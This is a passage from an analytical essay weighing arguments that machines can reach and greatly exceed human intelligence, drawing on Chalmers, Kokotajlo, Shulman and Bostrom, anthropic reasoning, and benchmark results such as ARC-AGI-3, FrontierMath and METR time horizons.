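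Chalmers considers several objections. Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce, but if so, an artificial system could perhaps use those processes too. John Searle and Ned Block argue that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, since a system that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He takes most seriously the objection that something nonphysical affects what the brain does. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

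The second premise looks like the weak one. Chalmers supports it by noting that a computer can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, but a computer that could track every particle in a brain may never exist. A coarser emulation needs less computing power, but it requires finding out which details matter and then measuring them in a real brain. Biologists published a wiring map of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. The map didn't include the strength of the connections, and decades later nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does.

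Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. One could reply that evolution needed enormous luck. Chalmers responds by rewording the premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the argument clearer but doesn't show how lucky evolution was.

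### Is the brain too complicated to imitate?

Sceptics also cite the brain, arguing that a machine with the same abilities must be far off because the brain is extraordinarily complex, learns from very little data, and is something neuroscientists are a long way from understanding. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that these facts are almost no evidence either way.

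Suppose a simple artificial neural network ten times the size of a brain would be enough for human-level intelligence. Evolution still wouldn't have given us simple brains ten times as big. They would use ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal, and a child who needed ten times as much experience to learn would be more likely to die before growing up. Natural selection would favour small, intricate brains full of instincts, which is what we have. The brain would look much the same whether AI was easy or hard, so its intricacy is little evidence either way (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

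Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic of the late 1800s who points out that birds, unlike machines, can flap, grow new feathers, sense tiny eddies in the air and soar for miles without effort. Aeroplanes turned out not to need most of this. Kokotajlo guessed that they needed a good enough engine instead, and that they would have arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He then had an assistant collect the data, which fitted his guess.

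A sceptic can repair the argument by naming a property that AI must have and explaining why developers won't achieve it soon. Kokotajlo sketched one such argument. Perhaps a machine can't run a company or design new chips unless it learns from as few examples as a person does, and perhaps making networks bigger won't make that possible. He wasn't persuaded, but he thought it was the right kind of argument.

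Readers raised several objections to the comparison with flight. One suggested that fusion supports the opposite conclusion. Another noted that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, so flight may be the easier problem. Langley's engine also shows that a good power-to-weight ratio wasn't enough to achieve flight. Kokotajlo would presumably answer that engines determined the decade in which someone first flew, even if insight determined who it was.

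It is also unclear which quantity corresponds to the engine in the case of intelligence. Kokotajlo suggested the size of the network and the length of its training, with a human brain and a human lifetime as the benchmarks. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10^15 operations per second, gives roughly 10^24 operations over thirty years. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twenty times that to train GPT-4 in 2022, so by this measure developers passed the human benchmark years ago. They haven't reached it yet in network size, since the leading language models whose sizes are public have at most a few trillion adjustable connections, compared with something like 100 trillion in a brain.

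These objections all concern his weak positive claim that AI should arrive soon after networks are big enough. He says himself that flight is only weak evidence for this claim and that someone should study other inventions with natural counterparts. The objections don't address his main point, that a sceptic has to do more than describe how marvellous the brain is.

### How lucky was evolution?

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, ask how much luck evolution needed to produce human-level intelligence. They compare a case where it evolves on most planets that have life with a case where it evolves on one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everybody who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. This selection effect is more thorough than the horse dealer's, because nobody could ever have observed the failures.

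Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compare intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we probably wouldn't find any on Earth, so its presence in bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't that hard. The same reasoning is suspect for intelligence, because we would find intelligence on our own planet no matter how hard it was to evolve.

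How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from the fact that one exists. There are two leading answers:

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA).** Reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers of some chosen kind, such as all evolved intelligent beings.
- **The self-indication assumption (SIA).** Since you exist, favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Its users generally combine it with SSA.

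Shulman and Bostrom illustrate them with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

On SSA, you start at even odds. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the odds become 100 to 1 for heads. On SIA, you start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, which brings you back to even odds.

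The coin example carries over to evolution, where the two hypotheses are that intelligence evolves easily and that it evolves only with extreme difficulty. On SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the observers, finding that your species evolved was certain on both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the fact that humans evolved is no evidence about how hard it was. On SIA, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily gets a boost of about 10^1000, because it implies that many more beings like us exist. Biological evidence against it of a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. Shulman and Bostrom note that this hypothesis doesn't fit our observations perfectly, because if intelligence evolved very quickly almost everywhere, few observers would find themselves on an old planet in a galaxy with no visible aliens, but SIA still all but rules out extreme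 difficulty.

Many people will think this is far too much to conclude from so little evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who thinks there might be infinitely many observers like us should be certain that there are. Those who can't accept this have to look at the details of Earth's history instead.

#### Crows and octopuses

Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved once here, but not that anything like it evolved twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, can be just as impressive. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

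So getting from the worm to an animal about as clever as a crow was probably not a matter of extraordinary luck. But Shulman and Bostrom caution that a crow's brain may work in a way that can't be extended to human level, as chess programs can't be extended to most other tasks. All these animals also inherited the same nerve cells, which evolved only once and could have been a fluke, so they aren't fully independent examples. And no other lineage has reached human level, which may mean that the last stretch is hard, or only that the first species to get there takes over the planet before a second one can.

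#### Picking locks against the clock

The timing of evolution gives another clue. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. A lock that normally takes a million years to pick will look no harder than one that normally takes ten hours, because both opened quickly by luck. The hard locks will tend to open at fairly even intervals, with about one more interval left at the end of the hour.

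An evolutionary change is a hard step if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in a given time is roughly proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, so we arrived about 80% of the way through. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps, it therefore arrives at least this early on about 0.8ⁿ of the planets where it evolves at all. That is 21% for seven hard steps and about 1% for twenty.

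This makes it unlikely that there were dozens of hard steps. Because such steps tend to be spread out, Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one has happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. If most of the hard steps were early ones, such as the origin of life, they aren't obstacles for AI developers, who already have computers and don't need to create cells.

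Even if the number of hard steps was limited, each one could have been extremely hard. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that our late arrival suggests that intelligence is very rare. The time intelligence typically takes to evolve could be almost anything, so it would be a coincidence if it were close to the lifetime of the Sun. If it were much shorter, we should have expected to appear earlier. The remaining possibility is that it is much longer and we were lucky.

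Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the claim that evolving intelligence wasn't exceedingly hard, while SSA gives a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support. They also point out that one still has to assume engineers can do what evolution did. That assumption needs separate evidence, because engineers have foresight and theory, which evolution lacked, but evolution had vast populations and billions of years.

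#### What it would cost to run evolution again

One way to avoid relying on engineers' cleverness would be to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate what this would take. There are about 10^19 insects in the world, and giving each of them a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons makes 10^24. They multiply by ten to cover other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and squeezing a billion years into one year means running a billion times faster than life:

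10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second.

Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the neurons are. (Their own inputs seem to give a low end nearer 10^34.) The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16, and they thought another century of progress at the usual rate wouldn't close the gap. The largest AI data centres now reach something like 10^21, which is still ten billion times too slow for the low end of the range.

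Developers simulating evolution could skip much of the work, since evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and mostly produced other things, such as immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether this would reduce the work by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25. If intelligence was a fluke, developers would also have to simulate a great many planets. In practice, they have made most of their progress by training networks on examples, many of them written by people. The estimate shows that simulating evolution is probably infeasible, but it has little bearing on other methods.

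### No natural superintelligence

If all these arguments succeeded, they would show that people can build human-level machines, but there is no example of a superintelligence in nature. The population in AI Impacts' example performs each task only as well as its best member does, and, as Chalmers accepts, emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it cleverer.

Concluding that human intelligence is the limit would repeat Le Conte's mistake. People have built aircraft that weigh 400 tonnes and others that fly faster than sound, though no bird does either. Human brains may have stopped growing because larger ones would need more food and make birth more difficult, and neither problem would stop an engineer. But the designers of large aircraft relied on the lift equation rather than on birds. The equation applies to a wing of any size, and they could test each new machine against it. Anyone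 who argues from the human brain to superintelligence needs something comparable to the lift equation, because there is no more intelligent brain to use as an example.

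## If machines match people at many tasks, can they match them at every task?

Machines already match people at some tasks, so showing that they can doesn't require an appeal to brains. Computers play chess and Go at least as well as the best people, and by 2026 they were helping to settle open problems in mathematics. Advocates argue that because machines have matched people at one task after another, they can match people at every task.

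Matching people at every task could mean that people can build a machine for each task, or one machine that does them all. A thousand separate programs might make the first, weaker claim true without making the second any more likely.

Even the weaker claim goes well beyond the list. Suppose somebody picks 100 cognitive tasks at random and machines match people at all 100. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, gives the chance that machines can also match people at the next *m* tasks as

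101 / (101 + *m*).

Suppose machines have matched people at all 100 tasks tried so far. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 99% chance that they can match people at the next task, but only about a 9% chance that they can do so at all of the next thousand. The same calculation makes it 99% likely that machines can match people at over 95% of tasks. A long run of successes is therefore much better evidence that machines can match people at almost every task, which is all that the definition of superintelligence requires, than that they can do so at every task. But the calculation assumes that the tasks are a random sample, and researchers did not choose tasks such as chess at random.

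### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against this inference for decades, calling it the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeats the comparison in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and gives newer examples of the fallacy, in which people described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much more general.

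A monkey climbing a tree does get nearer to the Moon, but it can't climb past the top, however skilled it is. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, wrote that treating early progress as a first step toward a goal "has the idea of a successful last step built in".

The objection needs some reason to think that the method will stop working before it reaches the goal. The Wrights' gliders were a first step too, and their wings and controls carried over to the aeroplane. Dreyfus also claimed that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. The monkey analogy doesn't support that claim, because a monkey climbing a tree isn't evidence that people can't land on the Moon.

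Dreyfus's own predictions about particular tasks did badly. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. According to the New York Review of Books, a chess program called MacHack had beaten Dreyfus. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported a robot arm that won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against people. These cases don't show that machines can do everything, but they do show the risk of calling a task out of reach without a good account of what makes it hard.

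### A list of separate machines

A method can work very well for chess without being useful for other tasks. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* describes a student's chess program that beat the student's professor in 2001. The program listed every sequence of four moves (roughly 1.5 million, at about 35 legal moves a turn), scored the resulting positions by counting pieces, and worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best option. The procedure is no use for translating a poem, because a translator has no list of legal moves and no agreed way to score the result.

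Bostrom made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Programmers got machines to play great chess with what he called "a special-purpose algorithm", even though the game might have seemed to require abstract concepts and flexible planning. He added that a surprisingly simple algorithm might also be enough for general reasoning or some key ability in programming. So success at chess is poor evidence that machines have the broad abilities people use to play it. It also gives sceptics reason for caution, since other tasks that seem to need those abilities may not need them either.

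*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI as AI that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure when the context changes even a little. So when narrow systems succeed at many tasks, most of the generality comes from the engineers, who study each task and build something to suit it. These successes are good evidence that engineers can automate a task they have studied, but not that a machine can handle a task nobody prepared it for.

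According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a test with Duke University on a game the testers knew, using a hand-built harness (the software that connects a model to its task). It scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

Success on a hard task is a good guide to how a person will do on easier ones, but it can mislead us about machines. Someone who can do research mathematics can nearly always work out a simple video game. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises the problem of AI systems that do better on complex problems than on simple ones, which is unlikely in people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.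 Yet it officially scored 7.8% on games where, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, people reliably score over 90%.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) surveys sceptical arguments, including the complaint that computers beat people at chess by brute force. It replies mainly that people need time to develop safety measures, however unclear the route to general AI is. That may be right, but it doesn't support the inference from success at chess to general AI.

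### One system, many tasks

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single learning procedure, but it needed a separately trained network for each game. Large language models are more general, since one model can translate, write software and solve equations without being retrained for each task.

An argument from specialised programs is an analogy, because it infers what one kind of machine could do from what a different kind has done. With a general model, an advocate can point out that the same kind of system keeps succeeding at harder and more varied tasks, and extrapolate from that trend. This argument doesn't require chess programs to resemble scientists, but it does assume that the trend will continue and that unmeasured tasks will follow the same pattern as measured ones.

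Three measures show how steep the trend has been. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests a system on simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

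| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.37% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at the March 2026 release) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, corrected set) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released February 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |

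ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant of these to generality. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's score therefore depends on how many actions a system takes, as well as on whether it wins. Under the scoring rule The Decoder described at the launch, if a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and a system needs 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%, for it.

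A newer and higher figure for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%, is not directly comparable with scores from the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter, which produced the 99.9%, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the older model reaches 38.3% with two similar settings switched on. Astra is a large improvement on either basis, but the 7.8% partly reflects the harness and is not the limit of the older model's ability.

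### Errors, and success half the time

Epoch AI corrected the FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026, addressing errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers and reducing Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The early and late scores in the table therefore come from different sets. If Tier 4 had the same error rate, and every error caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a score of 5% on the old set would correspond to about 9% on the problems without errors. The corrections can explain very little of the rise to 97.6%, or to the 98% reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

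SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, had worse problems. OpenAI audited 138 of the test's tasks that models often failed, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the test's tasks. Faulty checks lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so it isn't obvious whether the scores were too high or too low.

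METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the last figure in the table is only a lower bound. A correction in March 2026 also cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. And a model that succeeds only half the time would be too unreliable for most jobs. In METR's original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability but only about 15 minutes at 80%.

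The odds of success are 1 to 1 on an hour-long task and 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task. Both fit a simple rule: the odds equal the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. If the rule held for shorter tasks, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less. A model with a 16-hour horizon would be that reliable on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

The rule is only illustrative, but it suggests that the reliability gap could be temporary. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, the rule implies that a model's 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about eight months, and the 99% horizon would reach it in a little over two years. A sceptic who relies on this gap has to explain why the doubling will stop.

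### What agents still got wrong

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried tasks that no automatic test can score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the tables of data given to a model no longer resemble those it was trained on.

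They gave each question to an agent (a system that can act by itself) running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

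The agents started with ideas close to the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. A review tool supplied by Kirgis and colleagues never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. One agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data from a model's internal workings, found that none worked, and argued that none could. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this inference, another argument from past failure, "a huge leap".

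Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures. The results probably describe the agents of mid-2026 fairly well. OpenAI has released stronger models since, though the newest aren't better at everything. In December 2026, the blogger thezvi judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

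### How tasks get onto the list

A programmer can quickly test a bug fix by running the program, but no comparable test shows whether a research question is worth asking. Benchmarks need a scoring rule, so most consist of tasks with clear right answers. Developers also train models by rewarding successes that a computer can check, so models probably improve fastest at the tasks that benchmarks are most likely to include.

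Suppose there are 1,000 cognitive tasks, of which 300 are easy to score, and machines match people at 270 of those and at 70 of the other 700. Accurate benchmarks that covered only the easy-to-score tasks would show machines matching people at 90% of them, but the share across all 1,000 tasks would be 34%.

Advocates then choose which results to emphasize. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra highlights three tests on which the model scored 98% or more. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no result for the model on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. There may be an innocent reason for the omission, but a reader who counts only published successes will overestimate how general the model is.

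Sceptics' examples have the opposite bias. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that every version of ARC is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A very low score at launch therefore shows that the designers found the kind of weakness they were looking for. Once machines overcome it, the designers will probably find another, unless machines by then match people at almost everything.

How long each weakness lasts is more informative. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1, introduced in 2019, stayed below 20% until 2024. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it sixteen months later. Within six months of ARC-AGI-3's release, GPT-6 Astra scored most of the available points on it, even with the less favourable harness.

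The designers chose these tasks to be hard for machines, so success at them is much better evidence of generality than another victory at a board game. But the tasks are all puzzles that a computer can score. ARC Prize says that Astra's result doesn't make it AGI, and that games with fixed rules and goals don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### What kind of task would resist?

People would remain better than machines at a task only if developers had no usable way to score attempts at it and the skills machines learn on other tasks were little help. People would also have to be able to learn the task, since otherwise machines could match them without learning it.

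It is hard to think of a task that clearly meets all three conditions. Researchers, for example, learn to choose good questions from rejected papers, failed experiments and colleagues' reactions. These signals are slow and unreliable, but a machine could in principle learn from them too. It might need far more of them than one researcher gets in a career. This objection is more useful than saying that research takes creativity, because it could be tested by measuring how many examples people and machines each need.

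Developers might also make such tasks easier to score. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could train models to satisfy them. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviews raised many of the same faults as the human graders. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Including some good papers would be a simple way to test whether AI reviewers can tell the difference.

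Understanding AI names two other obstacles, the need for trial and error in the physical world and the amount of knowledge that firms keep private. It predicted that there would be many AI systems with different strengths, because knowing about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. General models have weakened that prediction, since one model can learn about both from published texts. Private knowledge remains an obstacle, at least until its owners share it with a model. Slow experiments also hold people back, so they affect whether a machine could outpace people more than whether it could match them.

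In 2021, Mitchell suggested common sense as an ability that machines might not match. Kirgis and colleagues provide some support for this. They note that models had still not reached the top of SimpleBench, a test of trick questions, although they had done so on much more technical tests. They also cite a complex board game at which leading models failed to improve over 30 attempts, even when they could write down what they had learned. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against this. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. "Common sense" covers so many abilities that both sides can find evidence for their view.

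Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for over twenty years that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the examples they learn from. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra was AGI. His objection is easier to test than Mitchell's because researchers can give models new combinations of familiar elements and keep the tasks private so that nobody can train on them.

Guanghan Ning has a private benchmark of this sort, called Witness. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, where it had nearly quadrupled the record. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built on common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on puzzles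 of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

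## How far above human ability can machines go?

A superintelligence has to greatly exceed the best humans at almost all tasks, not just match them. Whether a machine can do that depends partly on headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance.

A careful player can always draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine could beat one. AI Impacts lists other tasks at which people already get most of the available value, such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number. A machine could do these faster or more cheaply, but not much better.

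Much better Go than the best humans played turned out to be possible, although people had studied the game for more than two thousand years. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. By October DeepMind had a new version that won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace (2020) reasons in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that if the May version could have beaten Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the October version should have beaten him more than half the time.

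### The gap at chess

Chess has a lot of headroom too, and its rating system gives a rough idea of how much. If player A has an Elo rating of *R*_A and player B has one of *R*_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400)).

Every 400 points of rating lead multiplies the odds by ten. Understanding AI gives ratings of 3545 for Stockfish, the top chess program, and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. Stockfish's 706-point lead makes the odds about 58 to 1 in its favor and its expected score about 0.98 per game. In 100 games, Carlsen could expect one or two points, the equivalent of about three draws.

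The 0.98 is less exact than it looks, because Carlsen earned his rating mainly against people and Stockfish earned its rating against other programs. Elo ratings predict results only among players who have been tested against each other, directly or through shared opponents. Subtracting 200 points from every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs, but it would lower Stockfish's expected score against Carlsen to 0.95. The best people and the best programs rarely play each other, so the two scales can't be lined up properly, though no plausible correction would make Carlsen the favourite.

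A high rating doesn't rule out a serious weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program. He used a strategy that researchers had discovered by training another program to exploit the first one's weaknesses.

Nobody knows how much stronger chess programs can get. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts the best program's rating at 2902 in 2006, just above the human record, and at 3558 in 2020. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound. Chess has a finite number of positions, so perfect play must exist, but nobody knows what rating it would earn.

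Machines have less room to surpass the best humans at draughts. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), programs took about 38 years to get from beginner level to the level of the best human, and another 13 to reach perfect play. The best human, Marion Tinsley, lost only a handful of games in four decades. In 1994 he drew six times with the program Chinook before illness forced him to withdraw. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so even a perfect opponent could have gained little against Tinsley at his best. AI Impacts adds that programs could still get better at beating weaker players.

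How far machines can surpass people also depends on how performance is measured. Freedom to Tinker (2018) notes that on tasks such as recognising faces, the error rate of AI systems tends to fall exponentially, even after it passes the human rate. If people get 4% of cases wrong, no machine can beat them by more than four percentage points. But a machine that gets 0.5% wrong makes an eighth as many mistakes, which matters a great deal if each mistake is a missed tumour.

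Machines' large lead over humans at chess doesn't imply that they can gain a large lead at anything else. Understanding AI notes that chess has simple, fixed rules and players can see the whole board, so better algorithms and more computing power can always make a program stronger. Most other tasks depend on knowledge. A physics student who reached the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks wouldn't gain a superhuman understanding by reading another 180. For the same reason, Understanding AI predicts that machines will level off around human ability at many tasks, once they have learned what people know.

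This seems right about reading, but a student who has finished the textbooks can start doing research. AlphaZero became better than human chess players without studying any of their games, because it could play against itself and see which side won. A machine may be able to go beyond what people know wherever it can test its own ideas.

### Is the human level a natural ceiling?

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about where human ability lies on a wider scale. Judged by the number of neurons, or by how much evolution it took, the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, though people tend to picture the two as about equal. If all human ability falls in a narrow band on a long scale, it would be a strange coincidence for the scale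 to end at the top of that band.

Yudkowsky also drew a conclusion about speed, which is that AI might pass from average ability to Einstein's almost overnight. AI Impacts checked how long machines had taken to cross the human range at particular tasks:

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken | Further progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best human | About 49 years (1957–2006) | At least 14 years, by 2020 |
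| English draughts | Beginner to best human | About 38 years (1956–1994) | 13 years, to perfect play |
| Go | Beginner to best human | Over 30 years (to 2017) | At least 3 years, by 2020 |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years | 5 years, by 2020 |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled pictures. AI Impacts (2020) reports that machines took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft.

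Machines have usually taken decades to cross the human range, although these figures stop in 2020 and general models have since improved much faster on some benchmarks. In every row of the table, machines kept improving after they reached the top of that range. This is some evidence against a natural ceiling there, but the sample is biased because the table includes only completed crossings. A task at which machines had stalled just below the best people couldn't appear in it.

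Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why the similarity of human brains needn't mean that machines would cross the range of human ability quickly. Grace compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some go at hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. But someone building a first car from scratch, who has just got it to crawl, may be two centuries away from a rocket car. Similarly, much of the variation in human intelligence may come from harmful mutations. New ones keep appearing while natural selection removes old ones, so people would vary in ability however hard it was to improve on the basic design.

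This weakens the argument about speed but doesn't show that there is a ceiling. In a reply to a reader, Grace agreed that AI far beyond human abilities was likely, but didn't see how the similarity of human brains supported that.

Alexander doubts that mutations explain everything, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He considers several other explanations for why machines cross the human range slowly, one of which is that brains aren't built for chess. People may play it the way a child would build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks if her parents had locked everything else on her powerful computer. In that case even grandmasters use only a fraction of what their brains could do, which would explain why chess leaves so much room above human ability. But brains do seem well suited to driving, and self-driving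 cars had also got stuck somewhere between the worst and the best human drivers when he wrote.

Alternatively, the human range may really be wide. Alexander imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that improved steadily would then spend most of its time within the human range. But he reasons that if evolution got from 20 to 200 in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works, just as engineers can make a hydrogen bomb bigger by adding hydrogen. He admits that AI progress hadn't looked like that when he wrote.

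A more direct reason to expect headroom is that brains have physical limits that machines don't share. Apart from size and energy use, Nick Bostrom lists several others, which AI Impacts quotes in Joseph Carlsmith's summary:

- Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast.
- Signals travel along nerves at some hundreds of metres per second and through optical links at up to 300 million, roughly a million times as fast.
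- Machines don't get tired after a few hours, and people can copy and edit them.

The first two ratios apply to components, not to thinking as a whole. A language model needs billions of arithmetic operations to produce one word, so it doesn't think ten million times as fast as a person. But even a much smaller speed advantage would matter. A machine that was only as good as a skilled engineer, but worked 1,000 times as fast, could do a year of round-the-clock thinking in under nine hours.

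Some people suspect that speed is the only advantage a machine could have, because humans can learn to solve any problem that any mind can solve, given enough time. Even if that's true, a task that would take the best human a thousand years is out of reach in practice, and a machine that finished it in a year would greatly exceed human ability at it. Speed helps much less when the work has to wait for an experiment.

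### From human level to far above it

Headroom shows that there is somewhere to go, but not that people or machines can get there. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers tries to bridge this gap with what he calls the extension premise: if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI that surpasses the most intelligent human, unless something prevents it. His argument has three steps:

1. People will produce human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
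2. They will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending it will produce AI above human level.

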